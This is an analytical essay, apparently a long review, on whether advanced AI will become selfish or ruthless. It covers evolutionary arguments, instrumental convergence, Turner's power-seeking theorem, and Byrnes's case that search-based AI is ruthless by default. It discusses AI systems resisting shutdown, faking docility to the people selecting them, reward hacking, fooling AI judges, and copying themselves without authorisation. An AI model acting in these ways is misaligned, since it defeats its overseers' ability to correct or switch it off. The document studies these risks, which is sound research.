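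Nobody in these scenarios has to be selfish or ruthless in the ordinary sense. A module without experiences presumably has no motives, and an overworked upload may be as kind as the person it came from. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a bleak view of competition but gives little support to the comparison with psychopaths. The losers could even survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's resources shrank towards zero. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster because of the lost opportunities.

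Bostrom sees no strong reason for or against treating these outcomes as the default. If they are, perfect copying would not prevent them. Uploads could check every copy for errors, but minds would still change as they learn, and some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure.

Bostrom sees only a political remedy. A single country could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of life people value, but it would then be less productive than its neighbours, and selection would resume between countries. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could stop the process. This could be a democratic world government, or even a moral code widespread and stable enough to enforce itself. He admits that it could also be a permanent global tyranny.

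### What breeders can do

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems evolve in some sense, unlike Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who expect machines to lack a lust for power because natural selection did not make them. They object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI systems undergo it by relying on Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also meets, but he infers that it will make them selfish from what happens in the wild, where no breeder chooses which animals reproduce. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial for predicting what AI systems will be like.

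Dogs are their main example. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or at least keep them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. The selection was harsh, but it worked against aggression. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, and they have good reasons to withdraw a system that lies to its users or grabs power. On this view, how AI systems turn out depends on what the people who select them want, so domestication does not guarantee gentleness. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might want a lethal AI.

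Boudry and Friederich also draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's point that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents, variation comes from small random changes, and the environment determines which variants survive and reproduce. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from all their competitors, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and can partly predict what a change will do. Their foresight seems by far the most important difference. Borrowing seems less reassuring, since bacteria also borrow genes from each other, and that has made them more dangerous to people by helping antibiotic resistance spread.

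Foresight is less reassuring if competition prevents developers from acting on it. A company may want honest AI and still release a manipulative system because its rival is about to do so. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power, both risky technologies, became safer under economic and national competition. Airlines attract passengers by advertising their safety records. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 bombing of its flight over Lockerbie led to costly settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Regulation and liability law also encouraged safety.

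They discuss two weaknesses in this comparison. First, a general-purpose AI can fail in countless ways, unlike a reactor, which can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways. Second, engineers know how aeroplanes work but largely don't know how neural networks do. They answer that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. A further weakness is that everyone notices a plane crash, but a customer whom an AI has skilfully misled may not notice and may recommend it to friends.

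An intelligent system might also work out what its breeders were looking for and fake it. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is close to circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to have a reason to hide its selfishness. That is a good answer to anyone who holds that selection alone creates the selfishness, but it doesn't help if the selfishness has another source, such as the usefulness of survival for almost any goal, which they leave outside their argument. The problem can also arise without deliberate pretence. If breeders can measure only how docile a system looks, systems that look docile will spread whether or not they are docile.

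They also concede a good deal to Hendrycks. They expect much the same outcome as he does if AI systems go feral, copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision, including systems that seek dominance and fight attempts to switch them off. They can't rule out that human error or a rogue actor could cause this. Farm animals and crops have escaped before, and *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication "is not always a one-way process".

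AI systems might also design their own successors, a possibility between selective breeding by humans and blind natural selection. Kenneth Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that this would differ radically from biological evolution, where mutations are random. Boudry and Friederich find the possibility reassuring, since a superintelligent designer would have more foresight than any dog breeder and would be unlikely to submit to blind selection. But foresight within each line of descent doesn't stop selection between them. If several AI systems each plan their descendants carefully, the ones that plan to have the most descendants will probably have the most. The same problem led Bostrom to propose a singleton.

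Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, find another problem with self-directed evolution. They compare three kinds of population after a change in the environment. In the first, natural selection spreads whichever inherited behaviour works best. In the second, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the third, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the self-testing population adapts fastest, and more variants make it faster still. But if the test measures the wrong thing, more variants only bring the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its scores keep improving. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, since it acts on real results, but this may take a long time. The model doesn't predict selfishness, but it suggests that foresight won't help a population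 that is pursuing the wrong goal.

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article on what they call evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In their abstract, available as The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which breeders set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. This is nearly the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. The three warn that in ecosystems even very simple self-copying programs evolve cheating, parasitism and deception.

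They also take less reassurance from animal breeding than Boudry and Friederich do. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that animals stayed controllable because breeders selected them for traits unrelated to control, such as milk yield, which does not help a cow escape. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans control other species because of their superior cognitive ability. Imperfect control is also dangerous because it favours whatever evades it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Evolved manipulators do not need to be clever, since even the rabies virus, which has no brain, manipulates the mammals it infects.

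In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that cognitive ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be. But chess is a rather easy test, because a chess program can only choose moves. Developers now want AI systems that write software and carry out long plans, the same skills a system would need to escape.

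The other side also points to "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can copy and modify them. Users might then select for models that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, with many breeders instead of one, and that the harm comes from human intentions, as when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive. He adds that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on a single selfish type. That seems right if their tastes really differ, but breeders who all want more profit or attention could still converge on manipulative models.

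Boudry applies the same test to research on self-improving AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps promising versions. He counts it as domesticated, though it might look like an ecosystem, because humans chose the coding tests that largely decide which versions have successors.

PNAS printed his commentary in July with a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeders can evaluate complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI models have already copied themselves without authorisation, which they think opens a path to the ecosystem scenario.

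Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also saw only outward behaviour, and managed for thousands of years. But AI systems can act on a much larger scale than dogs. If a system did something disastrous once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests would have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. If its copies then carried out ten million tasks a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day. A dog with a similarly rare fault might never show it, and breeders can't select against a fault they have never seen.

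The two sides also disagree about what would happen if some AI systems did go feral. Boudry thinks this is bound to happen eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and he notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. In a footnote he acknowledges that early humans hunted several species of large animals to extinction, but he answers that humans, unlike those animals, would have well-behaved AI on their side. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from tame animals and still wag their tails. Feral AI might likewise keep some of its docility, at least for a while. How long would depend on the number of generations, and software could go through many of them quickly.

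The two sides are closer in practice than the argument suggests. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and want regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, and blames it for deaths from air pollution in places that replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

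Such a ban requires somebody to decide when an AI system has become capable of evolving. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that nobody has said how to measure this. They propose checking whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on changes in its instructions or memory, and act on the outside world, and whether the instances vary and undergo selection. Developers of powerful agents would have to keep records of each system's lineage.

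### An experiment with artificial markets

Most of this debate rests on analogies, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which AI agents evolved. Each run began with 20 agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

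Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fine for wrong answers but paid one unit for every token it produced. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The experimenters replaced each one with a new agent, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. They also ran a neutral version without money, in which they removed two randomly chosen agents each round and took the new prompts from random survivors. They repeated each version ten times.

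| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per task, first round | Tokens per task, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain why the agents changed so fast. With fines, an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. At 37% accuracy, it lost an average of 215 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. Prompts that told the agent to work step by step and check its calculations soon took over. Where tokens cost money, the typical starting agent lost about 209 units a round, and the survivors had prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

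The silent agents' accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to get hard sums right, and selection for brevity removed that working. Nobody intended this, and the agents couldn't have planned it, because they had no memory, no feedback and no access to the payment rule. The model that rewrote the prompts had no access to the rule either.

In the neutral version, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection, perhaps because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. That change was not statistically significant, but a similar drift may explain part of the rise to 94% in the market with fines. The fall to 10% is more convincing evidence of selection because it went against the drift.

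The cheap, useless agents only weakly resemble Hendrycks's selfish AI, although Pilgrim and colleagues draw the comparison. The agents never interacted, so they had no opportunity to exploit or deceive one another, and none of them pursued its own interests. The experiment shows that selecting for one trait can change another that nobody selected for, but it does not show selfishness evolving.

The experiment does weaken the idea that breeders get what they want. The experimenters controlled all the reproduction, which makes this domesticated evolution by Boudry and Friederich's standard, yet the silent agents still got most of their sums wrong. Breeders get what they select for, along with whatever comes with it. Hendrycks tells a similar story about rewards, in which people in Paris in 1908 gave a dog a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. After several more rescues, they discovered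 that the dog was pushing the children in. Customers would notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the danger is greater in work that nobody checks.

### Cooperative models and violent hens

Selection can also make AI agents more cooperative. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), in which agents repeatedly chose how much to give to one another. After each of ten generations, the better-performing half survived, and new agents devised their strategies with advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. These different results under the same rules count against the view that competition pushes all agents the same way. However, the experiment had no control in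 which survival didn't depend on performance, so part of the change may have come from the way new agents wrote their strategies.

The geneticist William Muir showed with hens that the results of breeding can depend heavily on whether breeders select individuals or groups. Egg farmers used to keep several hens in a cage, where a hen could lay more than her cage-mates partly by bullying them away from the food. Breeding from the hens that lay the most may therefore produce aggressive birds that injure and kill each other, even though the farmer controls all the breeding and wants only eggs.

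In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), Muir described housing hens in family groups and selecting or rejecting each family as a whole. Within a few generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to about 9%, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. In later comparisons, hens from a commercial strain selected for individual performance died in much greater numbers in crowded cages than Muir's did.

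Muir's hen experiment supports Boudry and Friederich's view that the breeder's choices matter more than selection itself. It also shows how a breeder can produce aggression by accident. Companies that test AI agents one at a time and keep the highest scorers favour bullies in the same way, if agents can raise their own scores at the expense of others. Scoring whole teams would remove the bullies' advantage. But Muir's hens became peaceful towards the birds in their own cage, whose deaths lowered the group's score. Selection would similarly push a team of AI agents to treat people well only if harming them also lowered the team's score.

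## The case that pursuing goals makes an agent ruthless, however it was built

Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI depends on many generations of competing systems. Other researchers expect the first highly capable AI to be ruthless even if it has no rivals or predecessors. They argue that an agent searching for the best way to achieve its goal will use people as tools, or push them aside, whenever that works better than the alternatives, unless something in the goal rules this out.

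The argument doesn't depend on evolution or human nature, so it applies even to a mind quite unlike a human one. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014) argues that an AI could be less like a human than an evolved alien would be, since it need not care about food, injury or offspring. It might therefore have no greed or hatred, but also no pity.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the whole Earth into computers to speed up the search. It would take matter and electricity from people because these could go towards the proof, not because it disliked anybody.

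### Why survival and resources help with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop its owner from doing so. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines.

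Omohundro expected a sufficiently advanced AI to try to improve itself, behave like a rational economic agent, avoid damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and thought they would appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. He also expected almost all such systems to protect their goals from modification. Turning the chess robot into a draughts robot would lead to fewer chess victories, so the change would be very bad by the robot's present standard. An early mistake in a system's goal could therefore be hard to correct.

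Bostrom developed the idea, which he called instrumental convergence, in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as survival, better technology and more resources. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve almost any final goal. If so, greater intelligence would offer little protection against ruthlessness.

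One exception in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* is an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Another is a pair of AI systems that share a goal, where the weaker might destroy itself to leave more room for the stronger. Unlike a self-interested person, the weaker system protects itself only as long as this serves the goal.

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote the Lifeboat Foundation essay about "a superhuman psychopath", draws a more direct connection between goals and self-interest in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*. He considers two agents that could both use the same resource. Unless their goals are identical, each achieves more by its own standard if it controls the resource, even if both are trying to benefit humanity. For example, two hospital AIs that disagreed about whether to spend a budget on vaccines or surgery would each have a reason to seize it.

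This argument requires a system that acts on lasting goals. A program that sorts a list and stops gains nothing by staying on. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* gives the example of Deep Blue, which considered only the chessboard. It would not have sacrificed a pawn to save humanity, but it would not have bribed a judge either. Eric Drexler argues that people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from systems with similarly limited tasks. Byrnes replies to the commenter that people will sooner or later build AI that can run an innovative company for years, and that such a system can't ignore the world outside its task.

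### How often it pays to stay on

A small example shows why survival is useful for so many goals. Suppose an AI can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any one of three others. Now assign each of the four outcomes a value at random. Each is equally likely to be the most valuable, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on makes n outcomes reachable, the probability is

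n / (n + 1)

which is 99% for 99 outcomes. The AI places no value on survival as such. It does better by staying on simply because it then has more outcomes to choose from.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied idealised agents that move between states of a simple world and collect rewards. They compared two choices, one of which keeps open every kind of option that the other does, and more. Under conditions the paper specifies, if any assignment of rewards to outcomes is shuffled in every possible way, the choice that keeps more options open is best in at least half of the shuffled versions. In the shutdown example, it is best in three quarters of them.

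The obvious objection is that developers don't draw goals at random. They choose rewards to produce particular behaviour, so what is true of most possible goals need not be true of the goals their systems learn. A system that they train to accept shutdown may well accept it. The theorem also describes agents that choose perfectly, which no trained system does. Turner has since criticised the use of his result as evidence about real AI systems.

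I think the objection succeeds against anyone who treats "three times in four" as a forecast, but the number of options may still matter. Suppose training reliably gives shutdown a value of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the values of the other outcomes are random and spread evenly over the scale. With three alternatives, at least one beats shutdown only 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). With ten, the figure is 65%, and with a hundred it is above 99.9%. A more capable agent can bring about more outcomes, so a preference for obedience that is strong enough in a weak system may fail in a powerful one. Developers could avoid this by making shutdown on request more valuable to the system than anything else it could achieve, or by shaping its other values too.

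An AI can prefer to stay on without hurting anyone. It becomes ruthless only if its goal gives no weight to the people in its way.

### Two ways to do something difficult

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes tries to explain why the goal would give people no weight. A system choosing actions at random would never found a successful company or invent a new science, so if an AI can do these things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes argues that only search and imitation can explain this in practice.

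A system that relies on search has something like desires about the future and looks for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes calls this way of choosing actions consequentialism, which is distinct from the moral theory of that name. It includes planning and most reinforcement learning. He considers it ruthless by default because the search keeps whatever raises the score, including methods the programmer never thought of. For example, a rule against lying only pushes the system to avoid getting caught, since it loses points only for lies that someone detects.

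His example in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026) is a student's program for playing five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. (RL is reinforcement learning, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The program learned to place its marks extremely far away, which made the opposing program crash and lose by default. The student used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps the best. But crashing the opponent counted as a win, so any other search method could have discovered the trick too.

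The trick was harmless because the program could affect nothing outside the game. Byrnes worries about the same kind of search in a system that can act in the world. Suppose its programmers reward it whenever a supervisor presses an "approve" button. The system could get the button pressed by being helpful or by kidnapping the supervisor's children. Programmers know how to write code that counts button presses, but nobody knows how to write code that captures what they meant.

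Byrnes agrees that a superintelligent AI could understand what its designers meant, but he doesn't think this would help. He borrows an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive and explain that they created humans and intended them to eat their own children, but made a mistake. People would understand the aliens and still refuse to be corrected.

Giving the AI several goals or making it an imperfect planner wouldn't help either. Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an agent that has no concern for others in their own right, whatever else it wants. An AI that wanted a balanced supply of paperclips and staples would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. Such an AI might behave impeccably for years while it depended on people, and betray them as soon as it no longer needed them.

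Language models are an exception, in his view, because they mostly imitate people. But he doubts that imitation can lead to superintelligence. Humans had no textbooks from a more advanced species, and still invented writing, science and industry with the brains they had in the Stone Age. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new sciences, they would need some way to decide which ideas to keep. Errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right. The alternative would be to keep what worked, which means judging ideas by their consequences, and after enough centuries this process would have shaped the models far more than the human text they started from.

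Byrnes concludes that superintelligence will be ruthless however it arrives, unless researchers discover how to prevent it. He argues that language models will stop short of superintelligence if they continue to rely on imitation, and that someone will then build it by another method. If someone does get language models past that limit, it will be by adding powerful search. He thinks the first outcome is more likely.

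The step from testing ideas to ruthlessness seems to be the weakest. Engineers who test whether bridges stand up acquire true beliefs about bridges, and the tests don't make them callous. One reader similarly noted that people constantly learn from surprising observations without imitating anyone or pursuing a dangerous goal. Byrnes answered that this kind of learning changes beliefs but doesn't determine what to do in an unfamiliar situation. That is true, but then he still has to show that the values guiding those choices would deteriorate.

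### Where human kindness comes from

Humans are a difficult case for this argument. Byrnes believes that the human brain also works by search and reinforcement learning, yet most people care about others. He gives the example of Alice, a retired hospice nurse snowed in with her dying daughter. Nobody will arrive in time or ever know what Alice did. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her position would comfort the daughter. A sceptical reader replied that parental instincts are unusually strong, and that many people neglect their elderly parents. But even if people cared only about their own children, that would show that an agent can pursue goals without being wholly ruthless.

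Byrnes attributes this concern to social instincts. On this account, evolution gave humans an unusual set of inner rewards that make friendship pleasant and a friend's suffering painful, and an AI is dangerous because it lacks them. Evolution is the source of kindness here, rather than of selfishness as in the earlier arguments.

Developers can't easily repeat what evolution did. Evolution selected among different sets of instincts in an enormous number of animals, while developers normally write the reward rule themselves because they can't afford millions of full-scale training runs. Byrnes uses a 2020 estimate to suggest that evolution took about as much computation as training the language model GPT-5 a quadrillion times.

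Hall had reached a similar diagnosis by 2000, in an essay he quotes in Foresight Institute's *Superhuman psychopaths*. He regarded conscience as a separate part of the human mind that general intelligence can't replace, however advanced it becomes, so designers would have to build it. He thought improving on the human version looked "depressingly easy", because babies evolved to cope with the nastiest surroundings they might meet, so they start out selfish and have to learn manners, whereas an AI could start out nice and learn selfishness only if it had to.

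Byrnes is much less hopeful. He thinks that a solution probably exists, since humans are an example of one, but that nobody knows what it is. More than 25 years after Hall's essay, there is still no agreed design for an artificial conscience, which suggests that designing one isn't easy. Even so, the human example means that the argument gives a reason to expect ruthlessness only from goal-seeking AI built with present methods, not from every possible agent that pursues goals.

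### Could training make a goal-seeking AI kind?

Several of Byrnes's readers think present methods could be good enough. One of them compared training AI to the way humans became trustworthy. Our ancestors preferred allies who seemed kind, and the easiest way to seem kind was usually to be kind. Someone who only pretended to care about friends would have to keep up the act for decades and would probably slip. Developers could put AI systems under the same pressure. They also have better tools than our ancestors did, because they can record everything a system does, test it in altered situations and partly inspect its internal workings.

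Byrnes replied that pretending is easy. People can discuss a television character and then the actor who plays her without getting confused. He thinks lying tires people because it is emotionally unpleasant, and a ruthless machine would not have that problem. Such a machine could also copy any behaviour that makes kind agents successful, and drop it when it stopped helping.

By the same logic, evolution ought to have produced people who coldly maximise their number of grandchildren, since they could copy everything that loving parents do. Byrnes raises this problem himself and answers that evolution had no way to write such a goal into a brain, and that humans aren't good enough at long-term planning to benefit from it. Both answers are plausible, but the second implies that kindness is the better strategy until an agent is extremely good at planning, and nobody knows how good it would have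 to be.

Developers might also use other AI systems as judges that reward honest behaviour and penalise cheating. Byrnes expects a powerful search to discover how to fool any fixed judge. The board game Go provides some evidence for this. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games, using less than 14% of the computation that was used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into terrible blunders, not by being especially good at Go. Repeatedly repairing a judge would make it harder to fool, though it's unclear how much harder.

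Victor Levoso, another reader, questioned whether search and imitation are alternatives. Humans invent things by pursuing goals, and their social instincts keep them from being ruthless. An AI that imitated people deeply enough might inherit both the inventiveness and the restraint. Levoso was arguing the optimists' side, but suspects that in practice developers would accidentally make such a system ruthless. Someone else in the discussion thought an AI had a better than 50% chance of keeping its good character if developers kept reinforcing that character while the AI learned, but was less confident about superintelligence.

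Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the process by which he learned it. He also doubts that character training would keep working. It relies on people who write "I will be honest" usually going on to write something honest. If they had always gone on to lie, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model's learning takes it from human writing, the less reason there is to expect that pattern to hold. This is a good reason to worry about character training, but not to expect it to fail, because a model might use the values it already has to decide what to learn next.

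### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Byrnes's conclusion about superintelligence depends on imitation having a limit. In February 2026 he wrote that models powered by imitation would never work things out far beyond the human data they learned from. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with the company's language model, Claude. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann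 Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data.

Byrnes could reply that even this isn't far beyond human data in the sense he intended. In his 2026 discussion of large language models (LLMs), *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he says that mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand earlier AI results using concepts they already knew. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and overtook centuries of human knowledge within 72 hours. By this standard, it matters whether the Riemann proof contains ideas that experts will need years to absorb. But the standard is so demanding that most human mathematicians would fail it too.

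The proof doesn't test imitation alone either, because such models also go through reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning contributes little to what they can do. He suggests that even if it took up half of the computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model absorbs in training. A reader objected that some information matters far more than the rest, since a small change to a model's goals or way of reasoning could transform it, while knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for has no bearing on safety.

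Suppose a problem requires 20 correct steps in a row, and a model fresh from pretraining gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed about 36% of the time. The training has then made a hopeless problem manageable, even though, as Byrnes would rightly say, the model could already take every step before it.

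The same arithmetic makes one of Byrnes's tests hard to apply. He has said he might be confused by a non-psychopathic model that achieved results which, before reinforcement learning, had a chance of perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ even with the cleverest sampling. If each step has a 10% chance of success, any 100-step proof is that improbable in a single attempt. But a program that checked each step and retried the failures would need only about 1,000 tries. Without knowing how Claude would have done before reinforcement learning with that kind of help, nobody can say whether the Riemann proof was improbable enough to count. Byrnes would be more surprised by a harmless model whose written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and most surprised by one that had skipped pretraining.

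The proof therefore counts against at least part of his position. If it came mostly from imitation, then imitation can go much further than he suggested, and superintelligence may not need the dangerous kind of search. If it came mostly from reinforcement learning, then search already matters a great deal in language models, and he should expect them to be more ruthless than he has allowed.

Mathematics is a poor test of that ruthlessness, though. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so unless it had a bug, an honest model and a ruthless one would both have to produce a valid proof. Claude didn't turn the Earth into computers, as Minsky imagined an AI might, but it had neither the power nor the need to do so.

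### Enhanced people keep their social instincts

The argument gives much less reason to worry about enhanced people. If Byrnes is right about the brain, people already pursue goals by search, and their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A drug or gene edit that improved memory would presumably leave those instincts unchanged. When a reader suggested that Byrnes's reasoning implies humans would be ruthless, he replied that it would be strange to infer this from one fact about the brain when anyone can observe how people behave.

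Instrumental convergence still applies to enhanced humans. Someone who expected to live for a thousand years would have more to lose by dying and more use for money and influence. But most people's goals include the welfare of at least some others, which would make many ruthless ways of getting rich unattractive even if they worked.

This protection lasts only as long as the instincts do. Byrnes notes that human sociopaths can be intelligent and competent, so people evidently don't need a conscience to be capable. An edit that weakened someone's conscience might have no effect on their test scores or their work, and nobody would notice the damage until it was too late. A person who had no conscience to begin with and became far more intelligent would be close to the AI that Byrnes describes.

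Uploads are harder to predict. Byrnes concedes that to become nice, a human may need to grow up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed. An upload copied from an adult would already have grown up that way, but it might spend centuries of subjective time inside a computer, with no body and its own copies for company. To stay nice, it would have to keep its instincts in conditions quite unlike those in which they evolved, and anyone with access to its file could edit those instincts.

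## The case that agents do not inherit the values of the process that builds them

Byrnes traces human kindness to social instincts that natural selection produced. If he is right, natural selection takes no account of suffering, yet it produced people who hate to see a friend in pain. This would count against premise 2, the claim that a mind reflects the process that made it.

The counterargument is that a process that selects for some result produces agents with whatever motives happened to bring about that result during the selection, which may or may not include wanting the result itself. A farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk ends up with cows that give a lot of milk but don't want to give it. Competition to leave descendants could similarly produce an animal with no wish for descendants, and perhaps no wish to compete.

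### What selection favoured and what people want

Humans are the usual example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years, argues in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* that people are adaptation executers. They act on tastes and instincts that used to spread their ancestors' genes, whether or not these still have that effect. A fitness maximiser would work out which action would spread its genes most, and do that. Yudkowsky took the idea from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology.

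Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who sought them out were more likely to survive. Modern people have the same taste buds but live near shops that sell ice cream. Yudkowsky remarks that someone whose only goal was to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Sucralose is an even clearer case. People buy it because it tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy, even though the taste for sweetness evolved because sweet foods supplied energy. Similarly, a woman salts her eggs because she likes salt, which her ancestors needed, so it would be a mistake to ask how salting them increases her number of grandchildren.

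Contraception is the most striking example because it directly prevents reproduction. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that people have no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and that sexual pleasure doesn't depend on whether conception is possible. Parental love doesn't depend on passing on genes either. In traditional societies people often adopt relatives' children, which Hamilton's rule could explain, but many modern couples adopt a stranger's child and love it as their own. And if an illness makes a two-year-old infertile, the parents don't lose interest, even though the child can no longer pass on their genes.

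Yudkowsky's explanation is that no animal's brain could have represented the goal of inclusive fitness, which nobody had an explicit concept of before the twentieth century. Natural selection could only attach rewards to things close at hand that tended to go with having descendants, such as ripe fruit, sex and reliable allies. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of those things. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the writer Scott Alexander gives the example of evolution supplying his hunger, while he worked out for himself that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

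Some people seem to care about descendants for their own sake. Kings and nobles planned marriages to extend their bloodlines, and a few men today father as many children as they can. But this is far from maximising fitness. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes an offer to kill you now and use your atoms to build a being that will spread your particular genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximiser would accept, but almost everyone would be horrified.

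What people want might eventually match what selection favours. Yudkowsky thinks another billion years of natural selection might produce beings who care only about reproduction, like the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*. People who understand what selection favours can also aim at it deliberately, which their ancestors couldn't. In Bostrom's scenario, the few uploads who want to copy themselves soon outnumber the rest, which is a much faster version of the same process. So the human case shows only that selection for X can fail to produce agents who want X.

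### Minds that never had to survive

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people associate intelligence with dominance only because the two went together in the history of violent primates. Intelligence helped human ancestors rise in their groups, but "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination". They add that AI systems did not have to survive in the wild, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

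Zador and LeCun suggest that a species descended from elephants might find the fear of AI puzzling. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks people who imagine an AI takeover are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence in general, and he jokes that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer.

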